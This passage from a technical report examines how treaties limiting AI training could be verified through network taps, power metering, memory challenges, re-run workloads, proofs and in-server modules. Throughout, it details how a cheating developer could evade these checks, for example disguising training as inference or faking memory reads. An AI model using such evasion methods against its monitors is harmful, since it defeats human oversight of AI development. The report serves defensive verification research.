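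Cankaya estimates the cost at 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the facility's cost. This agrees with his parts list, which totals $35,000 to $60,000 for a unit worth about $12 million. An appendix to the same note gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent, which fits the parts list only with about $40,000 added for new transceivers. Some sites would need these before anyone could tap their fibers.

In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, storage traffic shares a network with management commands and traffic to the outside world, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. A tap next to each server's Qingtian card could therefore cover both edge and storage traffic. However, the tap would need enough capacity for storage traffic, and the verifier would find it harder to tell the two apart than in a data center that uses separate cables for them.

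### The compute network

Accelerators in different servers constantly exchange intermediate results when they work on one model. In training, these include gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model. A tap on this network comes closest to showing the computation itself. It could also rule out a secret training run spread over many servers, since such a run requires these exchanges.

The links between one 256-accelerator unit and the rest of the cluster can carry about 205 terabits per second, counting both directions. That is more than 200,000 times the unit's traffic to the outside world. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and connecting the splitters to an optical switch that selects one link at a time at random. An FPGA would record about 0.01 percent of the traffic, or 20 gigabits per second. The prover would not know which link the switch had selected, so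 it would risk exposure on any link it used.

The prover would label each transfer with the job, model layer and training step, so that the verifier could interpret a sample and re-run that step to see whether the numbers agree. The tap would probably have to store the sampled numbers rather than a hash of them, because a re-run often differs in the last digits and the hashes would then not match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes part of this analysis as unsolved, namely how to establish from recorded instructions and data that a cluster ran only the code its owner declared.

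Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between units would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent, mostly for the optical switch. Tapping links closer to the servers could raise the cost to 1.5 percent, mainly because many transceivers there would need replacing.

Supply could be a greater obstacle than price. A world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would need about 195,000 switches, at one for every 256. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and one forecast puts output above 50,000 a year by 2029. Fewer would be needed in practice, because newer accelerators have fewer links for the same computing power. Cankaya still expects the compute network to take several years and the storage network to take months to a year. Edge taps could come first because they need so few parts.

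A treaty could limit this traffic instead of observing it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve users but could not take part efficiently in a larger training run.

Cankaya's numbers show a wide gap between the bandwidth a unit needs for chatbot traffic and the bandwidth of its compute links. DeepSeek's large model has 671 billion parameters, so one full set of gradients at two bytes each is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending it would take almost four hours at 0.77 gigabits per second, which is enough for the unit's chatbot traffic, but about a tenth of a second over the compute links. Training methods that exchange data less often would make a bandwidth limit less effective, and Scher and Thiergart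 list progress in such methods among the main difficulties for verification.

### Copper, multimode fiber and encryption

Passive taps work by splitting light, so they cannot work on copper. Data centers use copper for short distances, usually within a rack. To tap a copper cable, a device has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct the data and send them on, which is difficult at current speeds. Cankaya sees two options, and both need a manufacturer's help. The maker of a switch chip, such as NVIDIA's NVLink switch, could add an output that copies some of the traffic. The maker of retimers, small chips that refresh a signal partway along a cable, could do the same. Today's retimers delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds each. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to reach production.

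Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap links even closer to the chip. NVLink is proprietary, and the accelerator's memory sits in the same package as the chip. A verifier would have to modify some of the fastest hardware in existence.

Whether a link can be tapped also depends on its type of optical fiber. Single-mode fiber has a very thin core and carries light over long distances. Multimode fiber, which operators often use inside a unit, has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers, but only over about 100 meters at these speeds. Cankaya calculates that single-mode links can normally lose the 5 or 10 percent of their light that a tap diverts and still work. Multimode links can lose 5 percent only if the cable runs directly between the two devices, but standard layouts route it through patch panels, which already lose some light.

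Replacing the transceivers and fiber solves this for about 1 percent of the facility's cost, or 0.1 percent if the owner orders suitable parts from the start. Even then, a tap uses some of the safety margin. Measurements from Meta's data centers show that the margin varies widely between links, and Cankaya expects the weakest links to fail more often once they have taps. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a training job that uses thousands of accelerators. On the newest links, which run at 1.6 terabits per second, the tap also receives so little light that it would probably need an amplifier.

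Most accelerator networks don't encrypt their internal traffic. Where they do, the operator usually has the keys and can give them to the checking facility after the session ends. The exception is confidential computing, an H100 feature that hides the keys from the operator by design. If neither the prover nor the manufacturer can recover a key, the tapped data are useless. The simplest solution is for the prover to switch confidential computing off in normal operation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, though customers would then lose its protection. NVIDIA plans to extend encryption to more of its links, so this conflict will probably become more common.

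### Work that stays inside one group

Some accelerators are so tightly linked that they function almost as a single machine. A tap outside such a group cannot record what its chips send one another. This matters more when the group can do more computation alone. The table gives the time each type of group would need for 10²⁴ operations, the lowest training limit among the proposals discussed earlier. The calculation uses an assumed speed of 40 percent of each chip's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, or in 16-bit arithmetic for the Ascend, which lacks an 8-bit floating-point format.

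| Group | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Links inside the group | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 8 | Circuit board | 5 years |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | about 180 | Copper cables | 80 days |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | about 300 | Circuit boards and rack-to-rack cables | 100 days |
| Google TPU pod | about 9,000 | about 22,000 | Copper and two-way fiber | 16 hours |

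The H100 is the easiest case because the eight chips in a server can do little alone, so any large job has to use the network between servers, where taps can reach it. In a rack of newer NVIDIA chips or a Google pod, a prover could exceed the limit without sending any gradients past a tap on the outer network. Google's pods use fiber, but each strand carries light in both directions, and the optical switches already consume much of the available signal, leaving little for a splitter. For these machines, the verifier would have to rely on the edge and storage taps.

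DeepSeek's model runs differently on an H100-type cluster than on a large Ascend group. To generate answers on H800s, DeepSeek uses 144 accelerators in 18 servers, which exchange data over 400-gigabit links that a verifier could tap. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) describes running the same model on all 768 dies of one CloudMatrix384. Of these, 480 ran the part of the model that relates words to one another, and 288 ran its specialized subnetworks, called experts. The constant traffic between these two sets of dies stayed on Huawei's fast link, the Unified Bus, and never reached the slower network between groups.

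Whether a verifier could tap the Unified Bus itself depends on what its links are made of. The CloudMatrix384 occupies sixteen racks, twelve for servers and four for switches. The first level of switches is on the servers' circuit boards, where connections are electrical. Each server has 112 links to the second level, which is in the switch racks. This makes 5,376 links in total, or 14 per accelerator. The Huawei papers give the layout and speed of these links but not their material.

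Huawei gives more detail about a later design. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mix of cables in a network that joins up to about 8,000 accelerators. Passive copper cables, used for distances of about a meter, make up 86.7 percent, and powered copper cables of about 10 meters make up 7.2 percent. The remaining 6 percent are optical cables, used for distances of 100 meters or more.

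Based on those distances, the links between the CloudMatrix384's racks could be either powered copper or fiber. Fiber is more likely, because the CloudMatrix384 sends all traffic through central switches, and Liao and colleagues describe conventional networks of that kind as dependent on optical links. If the links are fiber, a verifier could in principle put splitters inside an Ascend group, which is impossible in an H100 server. The verifier would need thousands of splitters for 384 accelerators, and recording equipment fast enough for the Unified Bus.

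UB-Mesh would be harder to tap because Huawei designed it to keep most traffic on short copper cables. In Liao and colleagues' analysis of training a 2-trillion-parameter model, about 97 percent of the traffic came from two methods of dividing the work, which typically run among neighboring chips. Exchanges of gradients between copies of the model, which usually travel furthest, made up 1.3 percent. A verifier that tapped only the optical cables could still detect a training run from those exchanges if the run was large enough to extend beyond the copper cables.

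## Power metering, memory challenges and re-run workloads

A network tap can't detect work that stays inside one tightly linked group of accelerators, but that work still uses electricity and memory. A verifier can check both without trusting the chip's own reports. The verifier can also re-run some of the declared work on other hardware to check whether the prover described it truthfully.

### What a power trace reveals

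A training step has three parts. In the forward pass the model makes predictions, in the backward pass the chip computes how to change the weights, and in the optimizer update it applies those changes. Inference has only forward passes. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and the chip's power draw briefly dips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

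Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. A classifier trained on other disguises still caught at least 99 percent of cases, whether they split up the update, slowed the work down or mixed in decoy inference. The best disguise combined decoy inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and so needs only a very short update. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time once they added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

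Accelerators already report their own power draw, temperature and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports about 98 percent accuracy in detecting training from such readings. However, the prover controls the software that collects them, and that software could replay old readings while the chip does something else. Petrie and Aarne value power measurements because a prover would have to modify the hardware to falsify them. They mention an early prototype from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) project, an added component that measures power at high resolution from outside the accelerator. The detailed published results come from later experiments.

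A verifier can look for anything the prover did not declare, rather than for training specifically. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle, reading prompts, or generating text, and fitted a statistical model to those recordings alone. The monitor raises an alarm when the current looks different from those recordings. Kimpson then hid 188 short bursts of training between periods of declared inference, and the monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

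It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held across 10,000 chips, there would be about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to investigate only a small sample, or respond only when several chips triggered alarms together.

The recordings of permitted work are another weakness, because the verifier has to make them on the prover's own chips. When Kimpson made training 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The monitor raised no extra alarms to warn the verifier and still caught ordinary training, so an obvious test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and then test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared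 work.

These experiments used one chip at a time, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. A company that serves many models would need a recording of each kind of work. The probes would also be harder to install in most AI servers. The H200 tested is an expansion card with its own power cable, but the accelerators in a DGX H100 receive power through the baseboard, so there is no separate cable to clamp. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring individual chips may require changing the server's design to put a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

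Metering a whole building is much easier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a data center. Training repeats the same step, which gives its power draw a regular rhythm that inference lacks. The method used this rhythm to detect simulated training hidden among declared inference. Real data centers may suppress the rhythm for legitimate reasons, so a smooth power trace is weak evidence of cheating. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that thousands of chips pause together while they wait for the slowest, which causes power swings that operators need to smooth out.

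### Accounting for chip-hours

A verifier can also use power to estimate how much work the chips did and compare that with the work the prover declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the work the chips could have done, too little capacity is left for a large secret project. Compute accounting needs ordinary electricity meters, because the current-sensing probes in the experiments above register changes in current but not its steady level.

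In principle, the number of operations N follows from the power P at each moment and the number of operations e that the chip performs per unit of energy:

N = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

The meter measures power (P), but the energy per operation (e) depends on what the chip is doing. Moving data uses energy without performing any arithmetic, and each operation uses more energy at higher clock speeds. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput also varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day as temperatures changed. A job can achieve anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's peak speed.

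A hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. Suppose that meters on the accelerators record 3.6 GWh in that time, excluding energy used by idle chips, and that the verifier expects a busy chip to draw 600 W.

3,600,000 kWh ÷ 0.6 kW = 6.0 million chip-hours

The prover declares jobs that add up to 7.87 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform at most 3.564 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic. If the jobs ran at 40 percent of that speed, they needed about 5.52 million chip-hours.

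7.87 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.564 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40) ≈ 5.52 million chip-hours

The declared jobs account for 92 percent of the chip-hours implied by the metered energy. The other 8 percent could be enough for about 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the strict limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The table shows how these results change if the true power is 5 percent higher or lower than the verifier assumed, and the true speed 10 percent higher or lower.

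| Power of a busy chip | Share of peak speed | Chip-hours implied by the meters | Chip-hours explained by declared jobs | Unexplained | Operations that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 40% | 6.00 million | 5.52 million | 8% | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 600 W | 44% | 6.00 million | 5.02 million | 16% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 570 W | 44% | 6.32 million | 5.02 million | 21% | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 630 W | 36% | 5.71 million | 6.13 million | None | None |

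If the declared jobs ran faster than the verifier assumed, they needed fewer chip-hours and left more time for other work. A modest error in efficiency doubles the unexplained share, and adding the error in power raises it to 21 percent. In the last row, the declared jobs seem to need more time than the chips were running, so either the estimates are wrong or the prover has overstated its work. If the hidden work used 8-bit arithmetic, the numbers in the last column could double.

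The remainder also grows with the site. At a site with 200,000 H100s, 1 percent of the chip-hours over 90 days could be used for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is six times the strict limit but less than 1 percent of the 10²⁷ operations that other proposals would allow. Power accounting is therefore much better suited to an agreement with a high limit.

A prover can try to widen the gap. Training software often recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, so the chip performs more operations than the model strictly needs. The prover could exaggerate this recomputation, or pad its declared code with useless instructions, to explain energy spent on something else. Baker and colleagues would either cap the amount of recomputation or assume that the prover's code is efficient and give no credit for time wasted by inefficient code. The second rule could leave an honest but inefficient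 developer unable to account for its energy use, so they suggest that the verifier could help such a developer improve its code. Well-run training already reaches about half of peak speed, so a cheating prover could gain at most a factor of two by running more efficiently.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a formula for the maximum amount of hidden computation consistent with a power trace, given ranges for the relevant physical quantities. Kimpson reports that this bound becomes much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared jobs. The verifier can then measure their speed and power use instead of assuming them.

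The meters need protection too. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and generators, and could compare the metered energy with the heat the cooling system removes.

### Filling the memory

A hidden training run needs memory to hold its model. In a memory challenge, the verifier loads data into a machine, asks for randomly chosen parts of it, and times the replies. If the data fill the memory completely, no room remains for anything else.

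The data must be incompressible, meaning no shorter description can reproduce them. Otherwise the prover could store a compressed copy and use the space it saved. Random noise works well. The verifier can generate it from a short secret key, so it doesn't need a full copy to check the answers, and the prover cannot recreate the noise without the key.

A unit of 32 DGX H100 servers has about 84 TB of accelerator and host memory. Filling that memory over one 400-gigabit link takes 28 minutes.

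84,500 GB ÷ 50 GB per second ≈ 1,700 seconds

Several links working in parallel would be faster. Solid-state drives hold more data and are slower to write to, so filling them takes hours. The machines cannot do useful work in the meantime, but half an hour a week would take only 0.3 percent of their time.

The verifier needs to request only a few small pieces of the data. Suppose the prover secretly reserves 10 GB of a server's 640 GB of accelerator memory. Each random request then has a 1.6 percent chance of landing on missing data, and 200 requests have about a 96 percent chance of doing so at least once.

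The prover's best response is to keep the missing data on another machine and fetch them when asked, so timing matters. A processor reads its own server's main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. A probe at the server's own network port can detect the difference, because a well-tuned network card's timing varies by only tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. Measurements from a probe across the data center would include delays from every switch along the way, so each server may need its own probe for this test.

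Distance matters less if the verifier asks for a calculation over a large block of data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a test that stores such a block in the accelerator's memory, then sends the chip random numbers at unpredictable times. The chip must hash each number with the stored data and reply quickly. An H100 can read 10 GB from its own memory in about 3 milliseconds, but the same data would take about 160 milliseconds to arrive over PCIe. That difference is large enough to measure from much farther away.

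Neither test can easily distinguish between memories that take almost the same time to reach. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, where 384 accelerators share a fast link, a verifier would probably have to fill and challenge the memory of all 384 at once, or first disconnect the servers from one another.

Ordinary work also changes the contents of memory constantly. A model's weights stay the same during inference, so the verifier can check that the declared model is present while the chip is serving customers, but in training the weights change at every step. A full memory challenge therefore has to interrupt the work, and it shows only that the memory held nothing else at that moment. Repeated wipes would still obstruct a secret training run, because the prover would have to start again each time or move a checkpoint to storage outside the wiped group, and taps on the storage links could record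 that transfer.

### Timing a chip's checksum

A related method tests whether an accelerator is running only the program that a verifier gave it. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, developed it for NVIDIA's Ampere-generation A100, which predates the H100's confidential computing. Earlier researchers had used similar tests on conventional processors.

The verifier sends the chip a program and a random number. The program computes a checksum over its own code, using the random number so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The program occupies all 108 of the chip's streaming multiprocessors and as many of their registers (the fastest storage on the chip) as possible. If malicious code tries to run at the same time or forge the result, the checksum comes out wrong or arrives late.

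The A100 took 0.4941 seconds on average to run a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.4964 seconds, then added a single useless instruction to the loop. The fastest altered run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold. About one in 200 unaltered runs would also exceed it, in which case the verifier repeats the test.

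That version used 99 percent of the chip's capacity but could not rule out an attack in which the chip runs altered code while it computes the checksum over a clean copy. To prevent this, the program has to rewrite its own instructions as it runs. The A100 cannot reload changed instructions quickly enough, so utilization fell to 75 percent. Lower utilization makes small additions harder to detect. Another version restored full utilization, but checking one answer took more than eight minutes on one processor and 39 on another.

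SAGE's verifier runs in a protected area of the server's processor, and Ivanov and colleagues assume that the attacker can change software but not hardware. That assumption is the larger difficulty for a treaty, because a prover that owns the server could attack the processor physically, or install a faster accelerator and use the time saved to cheat. An external module could do the timing instead of the processor, but the verifying party would still have to inspect the hardware. The method also needs a nearly perfect program for each type of chip. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out much of the A100's instruction format themselves, because NVIDIA does not publish it.

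### Repeating declared work

Compute accounting is accurate only if the prover's declarations are accurate. A prover could claim that a large model answered a million questions when a small one did, and use the time saved for secret training. To catch this, the verifier can use the hashes from the network taps to select some of the declared jobs and rerun them.

The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a fair comparison requires detailed records. Baker and colleagues list what the parties would have to record or agree on for an exact repetition:

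- the model version, the input and the starting values of any random number generators;
- the other requests that the chip processed in the same batch, because some models send a request to different internal subnetworks depending on what else is in the batch;
- the precision of the numbers, and how the software rounds them and handles results that are too large to store;
- the order in which the chip adds numbers, because rounding makes the total depend on the order.

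Re-running workloads causes the most trouble. Accelerators divide a sum among many small processors and often add the parts in whatever order they finish, so rounding can make the result differ between runs. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because it doesn't round sums. For other arithmetic, the prover can use software that always adds in the same order. Google trained the first version of Gemini on fully deterministic infrastructure, helped by the design of its TPUs.

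If the prover records how its software orders additions, the verifier can reproduce the result even on a different type of chip. During inference, batch size is the only relevant setting that keeps changing, and the prover can log it as a single number. Repeating inference exactly therefore depends mainly on software and record-keeping. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some experiments the random differences between honest runs were small compared with the effects of cheating.

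An exact match still doesn't prove that the computation was honest. The prover could hide precomputed results in the training data and write code that loads them instead of calculating them. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the form of the code. Each new set of weights W would have to equal the old set plus a simple function u of the gradients g calculated so far:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

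The verifier could then run each part of the program separately and replace the gradient calculation with a version it trusts. This would confine most opportunities for trickery to the forward pass, where detecting malicious code remains one of the main unsolved problems in this method.

### Who runs the trusted cluster

The machines that repeat the work need access to the prover's model weights and customer data, so the prover cannot simply send everything to the verifier. Scher and Thiergart propose a data center that both sides trust, but they call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues' version is a small cluster that both sides guard.

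The two sides could also use separate processors. Each would bring its own equipment to a secure room at the prover's site: a very simple control device and a fast accelerator that nobody has to trust. The control device gives the accelerator the inputs of a declared job but withholds the answer that the prover recorded, so a compromised accelerator cannot fake a match. The control device then compares the two answers, and the sides check each other's results. The installation might fit in three racks, which guards could watch much more closely than an entire data center.

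A cluster of this size could repeat many short inference jobs but relatively little training. Suppose a training step occupies 10,000 chips for ten seconds. A cluster of 256 similar chips would need about six and a half minutes to repeat it, assuming the model fits in its memory, and could check about 220 steps a day.

The prover also has to store the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that this adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model. Privacy may be a bigger concern, since some customers pay for a service that keeps none of their data. Possible compromises include deleting records after a few days, letting large customers keep their own, or having the verifier pick a random sample of hashes soon after the tap records them so that the prover can delete the rest.

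### How many jobs to check

A verifier can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a share p of the declared jobs is false and the verifier checks n jobs at random. The chance that all n are honest is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that would still escape detection 5 percent of the time, the verifier sets this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

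p ≈ 3 / n

If n checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that the false share is below about 3/n. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the data center, though the same percentage of a larger fleet represents more computing power. The table applies the rule to 200,000 accelerators, assuming that the verifier samples in proportion to chip time.

| Clean checks | Largest false share (95% confidence) | Equivalent in a fleet of 200,000 chips |
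|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 chips |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 600 chips |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 200 chips |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 chips |

About 160 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so an agreement with that limit would need about 3,750 clean checks at this site. A small cluster can repeat 220 training steps in a day, which would leave up to 1.4 percent of a run's steps in doubt.

The chance of detection grows as checks accumulate. If one job in 10,000 is false, a verifier that checks 1,000 jobs a day has a 10 percent chance of finding a false one on any given day, but a 99.99 percent chance over 90 days. A prover that needs months of hidden computing is therefore much more likely to be caught than one that needs an afternoon.

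The rule assumes that the prover cannot predict the sample and that every check of a false job exposes it. If a check exposes a false job only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. Sampling also tests only the work that the prover declared, so the verifier has to find secret jobs through the power meters, memory challenges or taps.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography could eventually replace the trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement would be that the prover knows a set of secret weights w which, with the input x and the agreed computation C, produce the output y:

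C(x, w) = y

The prover generates the proof on its own machines, and the verifier can check it without receiving the weights.

zkLLM, a system published in 2024, needs about 803 seconds of accelerator time to generate a proof for one run of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. An H100 can run a model of that size once over 2,000 tokens in a fraction of a second, so the proof takes thousands of times as long as the run itself. Proving every answer is impractical, but proving a sample is manageable. One accelerator can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 accelerators could produce the 3,000 needed to bound the false share at 0.1 percent. That is 0.014 percent of the chips in a fleet of 200,000.

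Proofs for larger models would require more accelerators. In zkLLM's published tests, proof time grew roughly with the square root of model size. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long to prove, and the same 3,000 daily proofs would need about 280 accelerators. If proof time instead grew in proportion to model size, they would need about 2,800, or 1.4 percent of the fleet.

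zkLLM also works with integers instead of the usual floating-point numbers. This barely affects the quality of the model's predictions, but it can change individual answers, so the prover would have to serve customers with the integer version for the proofs to match. The system hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret. Other researchers have hidden the architecture as well, but only for convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. For use with network taps, a proof would also have to cover the recorded hash. Otherwise the prover could submit a valid proof for an answer that it never sent.

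## Devices fitted inside the server

Taps, power meters and repeated workloads leave the server unmodified. A device inside the server could go further by reading an accelerator's memory or blocking traffic between servers. A technician can fit such a device without altering the accelerator, either in a free PCIe slot or in place of the management controller or a network card. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify, though replacing the management controller would disrupt the server less.

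### How a card reads an accelerator's memory

With direct memory access (DMA), an expansion card reads or writes a computer's memory without the processor handling each transfer. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes how a third-party card can do the same with the memory of an NVIDIA accelerator. The accelerator presents its memory, or part of it, as a range of addresses on PCIe. A transfer then takes four steps:

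1. The program using the accelerator tells the card's driver which block of memory it wants to share.
2. The card's driver asks NVIDIA's driver to "pin" the block, which keeps it in place during the transfer.
3. NVIDIA's driver returns the block's addresses on PCIe.
4. The card reads from those addresses.

The card's maker needs to change only a small part of its own driver, but NVIDIA's driver normally lets a program pin only memory that the program owns. This restriction suits a network card, which moves data at the program's request. A verifier's module has to read memory that the prover may want to hide, so either the prover's software must make each block of memory available to the module or someone must modify NVIDIA's driver.

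The card must also share a PCIe root complex with the accelerator, meaning that both connect to the same host processor, directly or through switches. NVIDIA warns that transfers may be extremely slow or unreliable if the path crosses from one host processor to another. The DGX H100 has two host processors, so a verifier would probably need at least two modules in each server.

Another problem is that the prover's software would be able to predict when the module would take its readings. NVIDIA guarantees consistent data only when the host processor submits new work or waits for earlier work to finish, so the module would have to take its readings at those points.

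### How a prover could falsify the readings

Each step of a transfer depends on something the prover controls. A modified driver could give the module the addresses of a decoy block. The prover could also redirect the module's reads by reprogramming the unit in the host processor that translates addresses for PCIe devices. NVIDIA's method works only if that unit is off or passes addresses through unchanged.

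Even with honest software, an attacker might be able to fake a memory read, because the request and the reply travel over exposed wiring. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that an attacker with specialized hardware could inject false PCIe packets. Petrie and Aarne also expect that a sophisticated prover might be able to fake these reads, and they suggest comparing the reads with power measurements and network traffic. One question they leave for future research is how hard it would be to invent memory contents that match a truthful network record.

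The prover faces a risk too, because the same connection lets a card write data as well as read it. A malicious module could copy a model or corrupt it during training.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that in normal operation, the host's administrators can freely read and change an accelerator's memory over PCIe. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, a firewall blocks direct access to a protected region that can cover about 90 percent of the memory. Data can leave this region only after the chip has encrypted it with keys that the operator does not have.

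This firewall would stop a verifier's module from reading the chip's memory. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed third-party memory access as incompatible with confidential computing, and its operations guide from that November still listed it as unsupported. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. Unless that changes, the module can read memory only if the prover leaves confidential computing off. The verifier could confirm that it is off from the chip's attestation report, which includes the chip's security settings.

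### A module in a free PCIe slot

Many NVIDIA servers probably have room for a module. The Cisco server described earlier has five card slots for north-south traffic, and an owner may not need them all. Each tray in NVIDIA's newer NVL72 racks has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty.

The module could copy the memory at random moments, hash each copy and store the hashes. In a later audit, the developer would produce the full copies, along with the code and input data that turned each copy into the next. This material would reveal a lot to the auditors, and skilled engineers might need a long time to check it.

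Petrie and Aarne would prefer to automate the check. The prover's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the module would recompute a random part of the result from the memory contents. They estimate 10 operations a second at 1 KB each, or 10 KB per second for each accelerator. Ten operations a second looks far too low, because many of the small programs an accelerator runs finish in less than a millisecond. At 1,000 operations a second, the records for 8,000 accelerators would grow by 8 GB per second, and the modules would have to summarize them continuously.

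Whatever it finds, a module in a spare slot can only observe, because the accelerator runs just as well without it.

### Replacing the management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) can already read temperatures and power use, and it can switch the server off. Gu and colleagues say it can also be used to check or change an accelerator's settings, including whether confidential computing is on. A replacement BMC controlled by the verifier could report these readings and settings, and cut the power if it detected a violation.

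Manufacturers usually build the BMC into the main board, which makes it hard to replace. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard instead puts the same functions on a removable card. NVL72 uses a version of this card that is about 10 percent smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections. H100 servers come from many manufacturers with different main boards, so inspectors would have to check each model for a removable controller.

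A DC-SCM connects through PCIe, so it might also read accelerator memory, subject to the same driver and confidential computing restrictions as a module in a slot. Petrie and Aarne consider its readings easier to falsify than a network card's because none of the accelerator's working data pass through the DC-SCM. Even its power figures come from sensors on a board that the prover owns, so the verifier should compare them with readings from an independent meter.

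Cutting the power is a crude way to enforce a rule because it stops all eight accelerators, including any permitted work on them. It also works only while the verifier's controller stays in place, so a seal or enclosure would have to prevent the owner from reinstalling the original.

### The interlock and the network card

A module has much more control if the accelerator cannot receive data without it. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposes an "accelerator interlock", in which instructions must pass through a separate processor before the accelerator can load them. Petrie and Aarne develop the idea into a device on the accelerator's only path for data and instructions. The device can record or stop anything that passes. An interlock is easier to adapt to unfamiliar chips because the verifier doesn't have to understand or trust the accelerator's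 internal design.

An early experiment shows how difficult it is to stop a host from bypassing a security device. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a security controller connected by a PCIe switch to a host processor and four ordinary accelerators. In the full design, the controller runs the software that operates the accelerators, but in the prototype the host operated them. The prototype's controller decrypted and checked each task, then sent it back to the host, so a dishonest host could have skipped the check.

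Replacing the network cards in an H100 server is the closest option to an interlock that doesn't require rebuilding a board. Each accelerator has its own card for east-west traffic, and everything it exchanges with other servers should pass through that card. Current cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle up to 800 gigabits per second. They also use DMA in normal operation, so a replacement could sample accelerator memory.

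Unlike a passive tap, a network card can decide which servers may work together. Petrie and Aarne propose that the cards encrypt everything they send:

1. The prover declares which accelerators need to exchange data.
2. Each card asks an outside authority for permission and for the public keys of the approved recipients.
3. The card creates a random session key and sends each recipient an encrypted copy.
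4. The recipients use that key to decrypt the data.

A card outside the approved group receives only unreadable data. The authority learns the size of every cluster before work starts, and could set a maximum. However, each card uses the same session key for all its recipients, so a prover that broke into one card could read or forge the traffic of every card that sends data to it. Some network switches also add up numbers in transit to speed up training. They could still do this only if they had keys, and the verifier would then have to protect them too.

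A network card is not a true interlock, because two other routes reach the accelerator. The host processor sends it programs over PCIe, and the other seven accelerators in the server exchange data with it over NVLink. NVLink traffic bypasses the network card and can reach 450 GB per second in each direction, nine times the capacity of a 400-gigabit card.

### What it would cost to encrypt each path

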